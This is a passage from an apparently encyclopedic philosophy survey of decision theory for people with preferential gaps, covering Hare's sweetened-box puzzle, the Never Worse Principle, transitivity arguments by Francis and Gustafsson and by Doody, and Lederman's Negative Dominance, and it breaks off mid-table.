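Prospectism also violates Weak Link. If someone asks the woman why she rolled, she can say that she would probably end up with something she preferred, which is a much better answer than any she could give for taking the plain box. The demand that she be able to explain her choice had seemed to support Hare's rule, but here she can explain her choice and the rule still forbids it.

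### Reasons without weight

A prospectist can accept that there are reasons to roll but say that the reasons to pay outweigh them, because 90 cents for certain is better than a five-sixths chance of a dollar. Doody replies that money is only one consideration. The woman can also say that rolling will probably give her an outcome she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had, while paying certainly won't, and that paying might give her a worse one, while rolling won't. Both reasons depend on how outcomes compare within states. Prospects omit that information, so under prospectism these reasons could never affect what she may do.

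Doody tests whether they have any weight by balancing everything else. The woman now has three options. The first, the sure sum, is to take the sweetened box, which holds the ski or beach holiday and 83⅓ cents instead of the dollar. The second, the side bet, is to take the plain box with a five-sixths chance of a dollar added. The third is to roll the die as before, with the full dollar in the sweetened box.

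| | Heads (1/12) | Heads (5/12) | Tails (1/12) | Tails (5/12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | Skiing and 83⅓¢ | Skiing and 83⅓¢ | Beach and 83⅓¢ | Beach and 83⅓¢ |
| Side bet | Beach | Beach and $1 | Skiing | Skiing and $1 |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing and $1 | Skiing | Beach and $1 |

On every completion the three options have the same expected utility, so prospectism permits all of them. The reasons for the side bet must therefore exactly balance the reasons for the sure sum. Rolling has the same prospect as the side bet, so everything that favours the side bet over the sure sum favours rolling too. But unlike the side bet, rolling also predominates over the sure sum, which gives the woman an additional reason to roll. An additional reason should tip an exact balance, but under prospectism it doesn't, and Doody argues that a reason that could never tip a balance is not a reason.

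I think the prospectist's best response is to agree with that last remark and deny that these were reasons in the first place.

That is hard to deny, since both facts sound like good explanations of a choice, and Hare's side used the same test to argue against choosing the plain box. But a fact that isn't itself a reason can sound like a good explanation because it usually accompanies one. When rolling turns out better, the woman gets more money with the same holiday, and she has already counted her chances of money and holidays. Counting the better outcome again just because it is better is close to what Francis and Gustafsson call an overall-ranking fetish.

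Ordinary expected utility theory gives no weight to the first of Doody's two reasons either. The shifted ticket described earlier will almost certainly turn out better than the level ticket, but the theory gives them equal value. We can't test the second reason this way in ordinary cases, because for a person with complete preferences, an option that is never worse and has some chance of being better always has the higher expected utility anyway. Doody could say that the second reason has an independent effect only when there are gaps in a person's preferences, but then choices without gaps provide no evidence for it.

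The Principle of Predominance also conflicts with more than prospectism. Stochastic Dominance has no implication for Pay or Roll, because by paying the woman gives up any chance of a full dollar. So someone who accepts Stochastic Dominance but not prospectism might hope to accept Doody's principle as well. But suppose she draws one of three equally likely cards, and her gaps survive an extra dollar or two:

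| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Skiing and $1 | Beach | Skiing |
| Second gamble | Skiing and 50¢ | Skiing and $1.50 | Beach and 50¢ |

The first gamble is better on card 1 and never worse, so the Principle of Predominance permits the woman to choose it. But for each of its outcomes, the second gamble offers an equally likely one with 50 cents more, so Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the second. Anyone who says she should take the sweetened box because it offers better chances has to reject Doody's principle, even though it looks modest.

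### The instability of Weak Link

Someone persuaded by Pay or Roll could still adopt Weak Link and hold that the woman must take the sweetened box in the original case. This middle position is hard to maintain. Rolling predominates over paying however small the fee and however likely she is to get the plain box, as long as she has some chance of the sweetened one. If the die is replaced with a draw that gives her the plain box 999,999 times in a million, and the fee is one cent, she may refuse to pay because she has one chance in a million of saving a cent. Without that chance, she must pay. So her permission to refuse depends on the same kind of slight chance that Doody objected to in Strong Competitiveness.

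Francis and Gustafsson doubt that Doody can stop at a permission rather than a requirement. The considerations in favour of letting the woman roll seem to them like reasons for her to *prefer* rolling. A general requirement to have such preferences would make some people's preferences run in a circle. Doody accepts that the requirement would be disastrous, but thinks a permission is much less serious because it never forces anyone into a bad series of choices.

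Doody finds another fault in the middle position. Suppose the sweetened box has $2 in it, and before choosing, the woman can add to the plain box either a dollar or a lottery ticket with a minute chance of winning a million dollars. The chance is so small that she would rather have the dollar. If she adds the dollar, the plain box still can't turn out better and she has no reason to take it, so she should prefer the sweetened box. If she adds the ticket, the plain box can't turn out worse and might turn out far better, so she need not prefer the sweetened box. Adding the dollar, which she likes more, apparently makes the plain box less choiceworthy than adding the ticket would.

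Her preferences are also intransitive. She should prefer the sweetened box to the plain box with a dollar, and the plain box with a dollar to the plain box with a ticket, but she doesn't have to prefer the sweetened box to the plain box with a ticket. Prospectism avoids this because it requires the sweetened box whichever addition she makes, and the Never Worse Principle avoids it because it permits the plain box with either. Doody takes the intransitivity as a reason to move from Weak Link to a view that permits the plain box in the original case too, but warns that such views have their own drawbacks. Doody later argued in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory for people with gaps can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

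## Transitivity and the case against ignoring gaps

The Never Worse Principle avoids Weak Link's problem with intransitivity. But the woman's preferences among many gambles also have to be consistent with one another, and there are two arguments that they can't be if the principle is true. Both concern what a gap in one state contributes to the comparison between two options.

### Treating a gap like a tie

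The simplest answer is that a gap contributes nothing, just as a tie would. She then adds up her preferences in the remaining states, allowing for their strength and probability. Francis and Gustafsson reject this answer because it can make her preferences run in a circle. Suppose someone has drawn one of three equally likely cards, and she is comparing these gambles:

| | Card 1 (⅓) | Card 2 (⅓) | Card 3 (⅓) |
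|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble D | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble E | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble F | B | A | A+ |

On card 1, D gives her skiing and a dollar (A+) and E gives her skiing alone (A), so she prefers D's outcome. On the other two cards, one gamble sends her to the beach (B) and the other sends her skiing, so she has a gap. If we ignore gaps, she prefers D to E because of card 1. Likewise, she prefers E to F because of card 2, and F to D because of card 3.

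Yet all three gambles have the same prospect, a one-third chance each of A+, A and B. Swapping F for E would look to her like a gain of a third of a dollar on average, and so would swapping E for D and D for F. After a dollar's worth of apparent gains, she would have the gamble she started with. (Bader had already tried to construct a circle of this kind, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that the published example doesn't quite produce one.)

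The circle refutes the strict principle, Strong Competitiveness. In a choice between D and E, only D is competitive, so the woman would have to take D. She would likewise have to take E over F, and F over D. Francis and Gustafsson call the corresponding requirement on preferences Strict Statewise Maximality, and they reject it because circular preferences are irrational.

This argument doesn't refute the Never Worse Principle, which permits her to choose D over E but doesn't require her to prefer D. She could be indifferent between all three gambles without violating it. If she can choose from all three at once, neither principle applies to the choice, because each gamble has a card on which another would give her something she prefers.

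But defenders of the plain box can't use the easy argument that the boxes come out level because the gaps on heads and tails each count as zero. Counting gaps as zero also produces the circle. They have to say that a gap gives no result at all, rather than a result of zero, and then it is less obvious what two gaps in opposite directions add up to.

### Exchanging outcomes between states

In the argument from prospects, Hare assumes that the woman neither gains nor loses if she swaps the plain box's holidays between heads and tails. Ordinary dominance then favors the sweetened box, because she prefers its contents to those of the rearranged plain box in both states. Francis and Gustafsson try to prove Hare's assumption from others that a defender of the plain box would find harder to reject.

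They say that a person is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes, X and Y, if it doesn't matter to her which of two equally likely states yields which. That is, she is indifferent between getting X in one state and Y in the other, and getting Y in the one and X in the other. They want to show that someone with a gap between X and Y must still be coin-flip indifferent between them. The argument relies on two general requirements:

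- **Transitivity.** If she finds X at least as preferable as Y, and Y at least as preferable as Z, she must find X at least as preferable as Z. This applies to gambles as well as outcomes.
- **The Sure-Thing Principle.** If two gambles have the same outcome in some states, she can ignore those states when she compares the gambles. She must find one gamble at least as preferable as the other if, and only if, she does so on the supposition that none of those states is actual.

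If two raffle tickets both win a kettle when a red ball comes out, someone choosing between them can ignore the red ball.

Leonard Savage introduced the Sure-Thing Principle with a story about a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy. As Baccelli and Hartmann explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), Savage left this as an informal idea behind several axioms, and most decision theorists now use the name only for the one about ignoring outcomes that the options share. Their own analysis assumes complete preferences throughout.

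The businessman has a preference in each case to carry over. The woman's reasoning sounds similar, but she has only gaps, since she would have no preference if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a principle for gaps, called Vagueness Sure Thing, in 2008. Lederman notes that it is stronger than Hare's Recognition, and that Manzini and Mariotti remarked on its conflict with Stochastic Dominance two years before Hare published the puzzle of the boxes. The Sure-Thing Principle that Francis and Gustafsson use is only the axiom about shared outcomes.

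They first show that coin-flip indifference is transitive. Suppose someone is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and also between Y and Z, and compare four gambles on three equally likely cards:

| | Card 1 (⅓) | Card 2 (⅓) | Card 3 (⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble J | X | Z | Y |
| Gamble K | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble L | Z | Y | X |
| Gamble M | Z | X | Y |

1. J and K both yield Z on card 2, so she can ignore that card. On the other two cards they yield X and Y in opposite orders. She is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, so she must be indifferent between J and K.
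2. K and L both yield X on card 3. On the other cards they yield Y and Z in opposite orders, so she must be indifferent between K and L.
3. L and M both yield Z on card 1. On the other cards they yield X and Y in opposite orders, so she must be indifferent between L and M.
4. By Transitivity, she must be indifferent between J and M.
5. J and M both yield Y on card 3. If she ignores that card, she is left with X and Z in opposite orders on cards 1 and 2, and she must be indifferent about the order. So she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

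The proof uses the Sure-Thing Principle in both directions. The first three steps go from a comparison on two cards to a comparison of whole gambles, and the last step goes back. The proof also needs a third state, so if we apply it to a coin, there must be a logical possibility besides heads and tails, such as the coin landing on its edge.

### Apples, oranges and poison

The proof applies only to someone who is coin-flip indifferent between some outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson therefore add a premise they call Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect that a person cares about, she must be coin-flip indifferent between them.

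Suppose someone has a gap between eating an apple and eating an orange, and eating poison is worse than either in every respect she cares about. By the premise, it doesn't matter to her whether she gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and the same is true of the orange and the poison. If X is the apple, Y the poison and Z the orange, the proof shows that she must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.

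Poison is also worse than a week's skiing or a week on the beach, so the woman must be coin-flip indifferent between her two holidays. She must then be indifferent between the plain box and the rearranged one, and so must prefer the sweetened box, though she never has to decide how skiing compares with the beach.

The argument is especially hard for people who think that only comparisons within a state count. On each card where J and K differ, one yields the apple and the other the poison. The same is true of L and M. Where K and L differ, one yields the orange and the other the poison. So she can make each of these comparisons card by card without meeting a gap, and each time the gain on one card exactly matches the loss on another. She has to compare the apple with the orange on the same card only when she compares J with M.

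The added premise may seem merely to restate Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people doubt Stochastic Dominance because of cases with gaps, and that the premise covers only pairs of outcomes that a person can fully compare. The premise might also seem to rank apples and oranges implicitly. If the apple is better than poison by the same extent on heads as on tails, and so is the orange, it seems that we could compare the two extents to find out which fruit is better. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the extents needn't lie on a single scale. This seems right. To see that an exchange between equally likely states balances out, we need to know only that the difference is the same on both sides, not how big it is.

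### What a defender of the plain box can deny

Somebody who wants to keep the permission to take the plain box has to reject the added premise, the Sure-Thing Principle or Transitivity.

Rejecting the premise means holding that a person needn't be indifferent between an apple on heads with poison on tails and the reverse. She has no reason to prefer either gamble, since she doesn't care about the coin. She would therefore have a preference gap between them, so that adding a dollar to one might not make her prefer it. This is hard to believe when only an apple and some poison are at stake. She also couldn't confine the problem to a few odd pairs. If she is not coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, then for any third outcome, she must also fail to be coin-flip indifferent between it and at least one of the fruits. Francis and Gustafsson think that anyone who rejects the premise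 would have to give up reasoning from chances almost entirely.

Hare's deferentialism, the most fully developed theory that permits the plain box, has consequences of this kind. Because its completions can differ between heads and tails, it can give the same improvement a large value in one state and a small value in the other. Lederman shows that Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks, may therefore turn down a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails, even though she values matchsticks linearly, is neutral about risk, and has no marbles at stake. Defenders of the plain box who want to say that gains in some states can make up for losses in others, as in the case of the sick child, should look for a different theory.

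Rejecting the Sure-Thing Principle has some precedent. The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people seem to let an outcome that two gambles share affect which one they prefer, and some philosophers think those people are rational. Francis and Gustafsson disagree with those philosophers. But someone could accept the principle for complete preferences and reject it only where there are gaps. The most natural place to reject it is the last step of the proof. J and M give her the apple and the orange on opposite cards, and she could be indifferent between the whole gambles without being indifferent once she ignores card 3.

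That would save the permission to take the plain box, but not the Never Worse Principle. Suppose we add a dollar to each fruit in gamble M. She must prefer the improved M to the original, and she is indifferent between the original M and J, so she must prefer the improved M to J. But she doesn't prefer the improved M's outcome to J's on any card. On card 1 it gives her an orange and a dollar instead of an apple, on card 2 an apple and a dollar instead of an orange, and on card 3 both gambles give her poison. According to the Never Worse Principle, she therefore needn't prefer the improved M to J.

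Someone who wanted to keep the Never Worse Principle would have to reject an earlier use of the Sure-Thing Principle, such as the comparison of J with K. The person would then be indifferent between getting the apple on card 1 and the poison on card 3, and getting the poison on card 1 and the apple on card 3, but only if card 2 is ruled out. If card 2 might bring her an orange whichever gamble she takes, she would no longer be indifferent. That is a strange position for anyone who compares options within states, because the orange makes no difference to what she would gain or lose on any card.

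(Lederman points out that those who accept Recognition must already reject Independence, a relative of the Sure-Thing Principle. But Independence, as Lederman states it, also treats games with the same chances of the same prizes as interchangeable. Defenders of the plain box reject that part anyway, so they can give up Independence and still ignore shared outcomes.)

Rejecting Transitivity is therefore more natural for them. They can agree that she should be indifferent between J and K, between K and L, and between L and M, and still hold that she needn't be indifferent between J and M, because only that last comparison has gaps. On their view, how a gamble compares with an alternative depends on what the alternative would yield in each state, so its standing can change from one comparison to the next.

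Francis and Gustafsson concede that Transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational, and one of Gustafsson's own arguments for it assumes complete preferences. They still find it more compelling than the Never Worse Principle. Giving it up would also make it harder to show that the woman has a gap between her holidays. She counts as having a gap, rather than being indifferent, because adding a dollar to one holiday doesn't make her prefer it. That test relies on Sensitivity to Sweetening, a form of transitivity that combines preference with indifference. If indifference needn't work this way, she could be indifferent between the holidays and still not prefer the one with the extra dollar.

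The defender can keep the test for outcomes and reject Sensitivity to Sweetening only for gambles. This division is reasonable because an outcome is the same whatever the woman compares it with, while the outcomes of two gambles can be matched against each other in different ways. But then she is no longer entitled to treat two gambles as interchangeable in other comparisons just because she is indifferent between them.

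### Doody's two buttons

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that any plausible decision theory obeying the Never Worse Principle will violate Transitivity. Doody restates the argument in *Hard Choices Made Harder* with an example involving two buttons.

A fair coin has landed. If the woman pushes button A, she goes skiing on heads, and if she leaves it alone, she goes skiing on tails. If she pushes button B, she goes to the beach on tails, and if she leaves it alone, she goes to the beach on heads. Taken singly, neither button is worth pushing or avoiding, since it only moves a holiday from one equally likely state to another. With both buttons in front of her, three of her options are:

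| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push both | Skiing | Beach |
| Push only A | Both holidays | Nothing |
| Push neither | Beach | Skiing |

Compared with pushing neither, pushing only A gains her a skiing holiday on heads and loses her one on tails. Compared with pushing both, it gains her a beach holiday on heads and loses her one on tails. So she should be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing only A, and between pushing only A and pushing both. If indifference is transitive, she should also be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both. If pushing both also adds a dollar to each holiday, she should prefer it to pushing neither. Pushing both is then equivalent to taking the sweetened box, and pushing neither to taking the plain box, so she must prefer the sweetened box.

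Doody's argument uses the possibility of getting both holidays or nothing where Francis and Gustafsson's uses poison. The chooser can compare each of these results with skiing alone and with the beach alone. But Doody has to assume that she values the holidays independently, so that a week's skiing is worth as much to her whether or not she also gets a week on the beach. Francis and Gustafsson's argument doesn't need this assumption, because nobody gets both fruits.

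### The impossibility result

Doody first presents the two-box case as a conflict between four constraints on any decision theory that allows gaps:

- **Neutrality.** If two options give the same chances of the same outcomes, you must be indifferent between them.
- **The Strict Dominance Principle.** If you prefer one option's outcome in every state, you must prefer that option.
- **Sensitivity to Sweetening.** When two options leave you indifferent, anything you prefer to one of them you must also prefer to the other.
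- **The Never Worse Principle**, stated for preferences: you need not prefer an option to one that is never worse.

Doody thinks this conflict is of limited interest. Neutrality is appealing if you think that states matter only because they determine the outcomes and their probabilities, and anyone who thinks so already has a reason to reject the Never Worse Principle. Supporters of the Never Worse Principle think that what you know about how the options actually compare also matters, which is a reason to reject Neutrality. So Doody replaces both with constraints that the two sides should find easier to accept, and argues that these conflict as well:

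- **The Never Worse, Likely Better Principle.** If one option is never worse than another and is more than 50 per cent likely to be better, you need not prefer the other.
- **Orthogonal Equipoise.** Suppose there is no gap between two options' outcomes in any state. If the amount by which the first option might be better, weighted by probability, equals the amount by which the second might be better, you must be indifferent between them.
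- **The Weak Dominance Principle.** If one option's outcome is at least as preferable in every state, and you prefer it in some state, you must prefer that option.
- **Transitivity of Preference.** If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you must prefer X to Z.
- **Transitivity of Indifference.** If you are indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, you must be indifferent between X and Z.
- **Sensitivity to Sweetening**, as before.

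Orthogonal Equipoise is the least familiar of these. Suppose the woman already owns the plain box and can add either a dollar or a ticket with a small chance of a large sum. Without the box, she would be indifferent between the two. She will get the same holiday whichever she adds, so her gap between the holidays has no bearing on the choice, and she should still be indifferent. For someone with gaps, Doody counts the amounts as balanced when they balance on every coherent completion. Orthogonal Equipoise compares outcomes only within a state, so it doesn't rely on the comparisons between states that critics of Neutrality reject. Doody says that if deferentialism also entailed Orthogonal Equipoise, this would count further in its favour. Lederman's example of the hundred matchsticks suggests that deferentialism doesn't entail it.

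The proof uses a version of Pay or Roll in which the sweetened box holds an extra $20. The woman can pay $2.50 for the sweetened box, or roll a die that gives her the plain box on a 1 and the sweetened box on any other number. Doody puts two options between these. One is the plain box plus $17, and the other is the plain box plus a bet that pays $20.25 unless the die lands on 1.

| | Heads, die lands on 1 (1/12) | Heads, 2–6 (5/12) | Tails, die lands on 1 (1/12) | Tails, 2–6 (5/12) |
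|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Skiing and $17.50 | Skiing and $17.50 | Beach and $17.50 | Beach and $17.50 |
| Plain box and $17 | Beach and $17 | Beach and $17 | Skiing and $17 | Skiing and $17 |
| Plain box and bet | Beach | Beach and $20.25 | Skiing | Skiing and $20.25 |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing and $20 | Skiing | Beach and $20 |

She must prefer each option to the one below it, on the assumption that she values money linearly and independently of the holidays, and is neutral about risk:

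1. By the argument from the two buttons, with $17 added to each holiday, the plain box and $17 is level with an option that gives her skiing and $17 on heads and the beach and $17 on tails. Paying gives her the same holiday as that option in each state and 50 cents more, so she must prefer to pay.
2. The bet is worth five-sixths of $20.25, or about $16.88. The holiday is the same with the bet as with the $17, so she must prefer the $17.
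3. If the bet paid only $20, it would differ from rolling just in which holiday she gets on heads and which on tails when the die lands on 2 to 6. The two options can be split into separate gambles for each holiday, as with the buttons, and they come out level. The bet in fact pays 25 cents more, so she must prefer it to rolling.

Transitivity of Preference implies that she must prefer paying to rolling. But rolling is never worse than paying and has a five in six chance of being better, so the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle implies that she need not prefer to pay. Someone who rejects Hare's claim that only prospects matter can still face this contradiction.

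Doody thinks it would be premature to give up on a decision theory for people with gaps and advise them to settle their preferences, since we all have gaps and some of them may be fitting. In Doody's view, the most promising constraint to drop is either the Never Worse, Likely Better Principle or transitivity. Those who judge options by their prospects must drop the principle and explain why it seems right. Those who support the Never Worse Principle should drop transitivity, but someone might then be able to lead them through a series of trades to a sure loss. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that this danger is a more serious objection to intransitive preferences than to incomplete ones.

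People who judge options by their prospects can point out that being never worse and likely better is a poor guide to what to prefer. Suppose there are five equally likely cards, and that the woman's gap between the holidays survives a bonus of $2. Here are two tickets:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Skiing and $2 | Beach | Beach and $1 | Skiing | Skiing and $1 |
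| Ticket 2 | Skiing and $1 | Skiing and $2 | Beach | Beach and $1 | Skiing |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 on cards 1, 3 and 5, and there is a gap between them on the other two cards. So ticket 1 is never worse and has a 60 per cent chance of being better. Ticket 2 has the same outcomes as ticket 1, each moved one card to the right. If we make tickets 3, 4 and 5 by moving the outcomes one more card each time, each ticket has the same advantage over the next, and ticket 5 has it over ticket 1. A requirement to prefer such options would therefore produce a circle, just as Strong Competitiveness does.

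Doody's principle gives only a permission, so the circle doesn't refute it. But Doody supports the permission by saying the woman has a fairly powerful reason to choose an option that is never worse and likely better. If so, she has a fairly powerful reason to choose each of the five tickets in the circle over the next, although all five give her the same chances of the same holidays and money.

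## Can a gamble be preferred when none of its outcomes is?

Someone who gives up the Never Worse Principle can keep much of the thought behind it. She can still accept what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that if a person prefers one gamble to another, she prefers at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not belong to the same state. An option with a certain result counts as a gamble with a single outcome.

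Hare's case is no counterexample:

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Plain box | B | A |

The woman has a gap in each column, but she prefers A+, which the sweetened box holds on heads, to A, which the plain box holds on tails. Negative Dominance requires only one such pair, so it allows her to prefer the sweetened box. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it, and Lederman proves that the two principles are consistent. So a person can choose the sweetened box and still say that her choice rests on a preference between outcomes on offer.

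Negative Dominance is hard to deny for someone with no gaps in her preferences. If she doesn't prefer any outcome of the first gamble to any outcome of the second, then the best outcome of the first is no better for her than the worst outcome of the second, and it would be absurd to prefer the first gamble. This argument fails if she has gaps, because not preferring one outcome to another then no longer means finding the other at least as preferable.

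### The mystery package

Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample in which you have a job offer and can choose between two compensation packages. The plain option is $160,000 a year with 35 days off. The mystery option is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days off or $200,000 with 5 days off.

On average, the mystery option yields $150,000 and 30 days off, which is $10,000 and five days less than the plain option. If each dollar and each day off matters to you as much as the last, you would presumably prefer the plain option. Yet you might not prefer it to either of the mystery option's possible packages. The plain option pays $60,000 more than one package but gives 20 fewer days off, and it pays $40,000 less than the other but gives 30 more days off. You could have a preferential gap between the plain option and each package, and your preference for the plain option over the mystery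 option would then violate Negative Dominance.

Suppose, for illustration, that your preferences don't settle what a day off is worth to you, except that it is somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000. At the two extremes, the packages are worth:

| | Day worth $1,000 | Day worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 and 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |
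| Mystery option, on average | $180,000 | $270,000 |

The high salary beats the plain option at the lower rate, and the long holiday beats it at the higher rate, so you don't prefer the plain option to either. But the plain option beats the mystery option at every rate. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that Negative Dominance, like the Never Worse Principle, involves an overall-ranking fetish, because both of the things you care about favour the plain option and the principle still rules out preferring it. You prefer $160,000 and 35 days to $150,000 and 30 days, but the second package is not on offer.

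Lederman uses a parallel case to show an awkward consequence of the example. Suppose the employer first lets you pick any of the three packages. You are torn, and you may take any of them. The employer then withdraws the two lopsided packages and offers a coin toss between them instead. If you must now choose the plain option, you may not toss a coin between two packages even though you were free to take either one outright. People who are torn between two things often toss a coin, and it is odd to call that irrational when either result would have been a permissible choice.

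Someone who accepts the counterexample can reply that the two free choices fit different values for days off, a high one for the long holiday and a low one for the large salary. No single value makes the toss the best option, which is why a rule like prospectism forbids it. But a person with a gap may ask why she should choose as if she had settled on one value.

### Marbles, matchsticks and Independence

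Lederman's own puzzle produces the same conflict from weaker assumptions. It uses Mira's earlier coin toss over marbles and matchsticks, which Lederman calls the Hard Game. She wins four of one good and loses two of the other, and she prefers neither result to keeping what she has. If the only reason to play were a rule that every game is worth its average yield, Lederman would happily drop the rule. But two more modest principles also imply that Mira should play.

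One of them, Unidimensional Expectations, covers only games whose prizes differ in just one of the two goods. It requires Mira to be indifferent between such a game and its average yield. This is little more than a definition of her attitudes, since she values each good linearly and is neutral about risk.

The other is Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Take any three games, A, B and C. In one mixture, Mira has some chance of playing A and otherwise plays C. In a second, she has the same chance of playing B and otherwise plays C. She should find A at least as preferable as B if, and only if, she finds the first mixture at least as preferable as the second. The chance of C is the same in both, so it shouldn't make a difference.

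The argument uses a fair four-sided die:

| Die lands on | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins 4 matchsticks | wins 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | loses 4 matchsticks | loses 4 matchsticks, wins 4 marbles |
| 3 | wins 4 marbles | wins 4 marbles |
| 4 | loses 4 marbles | loses 4 marbles, wins 4 matchsticks |

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to Mira on average, and so is the same bet with marbles. The Die Roll is an equal mixture of the two bets. By Independence, she should be indifferent between the Die Roll and keeping what she has.
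2. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another. She should prefer it to the Die Roll, and so to keeping what she has.
3. On a 2 or a 3, the Improved Die Roll gives her four marbles, and she either loses four matchsticks or loses none. By Unidimensional Expectations, that pair of results is worth the same to her as winning four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain.
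4. On a 1 or a 4, she wins four matchsticks and either loses four marbles or loses none. That pair is worth the same as winning four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
5. By Independence, she can replace each pair with its equivalent. What remains is the Hard Game, so she should prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

Negative Dominance forbids that preference. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman shows that the conflict doesn't depend on Mira's exact attitudes. It remains if she values each extra marble less than the last, or dislikes risk when only one good is at stake, provided that each one-good game is worth some definite amount to her. She can also have settled preferences about many trades, as long as she lacks them about some trades of marbles for matchsticks and some of matchsticks for marbles. One could try to avoid the conflict by saying that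 she lacks settled preferences in only one direction, but it is hard to see why that would be so.

The argument also works with the Sure-Thing Principle and Transitivity in place of Independence, if we treat each face of the die as a state. Replacing the results on two faces leaves the other two unchanged, so Mira can ignore the unchanged faces. Francis and Gustafsson's proof that the woman must take the sweetened box relied on the same two principles, so anyone persuaded by it can't easily keep Negative Dominance. Someone who wants to take the dollar and keep Negative Dominance has to accept Stochastic Dominance on other grounds.

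Doody's principle about options that are never worse and likely better also faces a problem here. Adapting an example of Lederman's, suppose Mira can have either a free marble and a free matchstick or a game. The game has a 60 per cent chance of giving her nothing, a 20 per cent chance of giving her nine matchsticks in exchange for three marbles, and a 20 per cent chance of giving her nine marbles in exchange for three matchsticks. If she can't rank the gift against either trade, the gift is never worse than the game and has a 60 per cent chance of being better, so under Doody's principle she need not prefer the game. But the game yields 1.2 of each good on average, so Independence and Unidimensional Expectations together require her to prefer it. Doody's own counterexample depended on which holiday came up in which state, but this one has no such dependence because the gift is the same in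 every state.

### Whether Mira must play

Lederman considers two ways out for people who think Mira's gaps are rational. One is to keep Independence and accept that she must prefer the Hard Game. Together with some other standard axioms, Independence allows a set of utility functions to represent her preferences, so that she prefers one game to another exactly when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. In her case, each function gives a matchstick some positive value m and a marble some positive value n. The Hard Game is then worth

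½(4m − 2n) + ½(4n − 2m) = m + n,

which is always more than nothing.

Lederman isn't satisfied with this, because it doesn't explain the preference. If Mira prefers the game without preferring either prize, she must care about some feature of the game as a whole, which Lederman calls "a fetish of a different but still striking kind". Each side has accused the other of a fetish, but the charge against Independence seems weaker. The sum contains only the values of the prizes and their probabilities. The trade for matchsticks is also worth making if m is at least as great as n, and the trade for marbles is worth making if it isn't, so at least one of them always is. The job packages have the same structure. The plain option beats the long holiday if a day off is worth less than $3,000, and the high salary if a day is worth more than about $1,333, so it always beats at least one of them.

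Tarsney and colleagues turn this observation into a weaker principle, Supervaluational Negative Dominance. One gamble is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The pair of outcomes can differ from one completion to another. They suggest that Negative Dominance may seem compelling only because it resembles this principle. The suggestion is most attractive to people who think a gap is an indeterminacy, so that one of Mira's trades is definitely worth making although there is no fact about which. Lederman finds the requirement to play easier to accept on such a view. But many people who believe in gaps think two things can fail to be comparable at all, and they can't explain the requirement this way.

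A rule of Isaac Levi's, which Lederman also discusses, would make the requirement less surprising. Like prospectism, it lets Mira choose an option only if that option is best for some values of m and n. If she is offered both trades at once, the rule forbids her to keep what she has, because one of the trades is always better. It is then unsurprising that she is also forbidden to keep what she has when offered a coin toss between the trades. But Lederman finds it implausible that she could be permitted to refuse each trade when it is offered alone, but not to refuse both when they are offered together. The rule also does not remove the oddity about the job. If a day off is worth $2,000, the plain package is the best of the three, so Levi's rule permits all three packages and still forbids the coin toss.

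The other option is to keep Negative Dominance and reject Independence. Lederman shows that Mira can still value a game at its average yield whenever she can rank all its prizes against one another, and can still follow Stochastic Dominance. A game in which she wins four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails is then worth one marble and one matchstick to her, because she prefers one prize to the other. The Hard Game has the same average, but she can't rank its prizes, so she may refuse it. These principles are consistent with Negative Dominance and with the gaps Lederman describes.

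We still lack a reason for Independence to fail. It would most likely fail at the last step, where Mira exchanges each pair of results for a sure equivalent. She is indifferent to each exchange by itself, but for Independence to fail, she would have to care when both take place inside a larger game. Defenders of Negative Dominance could point out that the Improved Die Roll might bring her four free marbles, which she prefers to what she has, while she prefers no prize in the Hard Game to what she has. This is true, but it explains the failure only if she cares whether a prize is preferred overall, in addition to how many marbles and matchsticks it contains, an attitude Francis and Gustafsson call a fetish.

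It doesn't help either that some philosophers already reject Independence because of Allais's cases. They generally think that a person *may* be averse to risk in a way that violates the axiom, but that she may also be neutral about risk. Mira is neutral about risk and would still have to violate the axiom.

### Lotteries over lives

In *Share the Sugar*, since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability in value. Their argument requires a case involving two people, but it doesn't assume Independence, linear values or risk neutrality.

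Suppose that a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable: neither is better for the person who lives it, they aren't equally good, and an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't change this. Two people's lives depend on a fair coin, and we can choose between two lotteries:

| | Heads (½) | Tails (½) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
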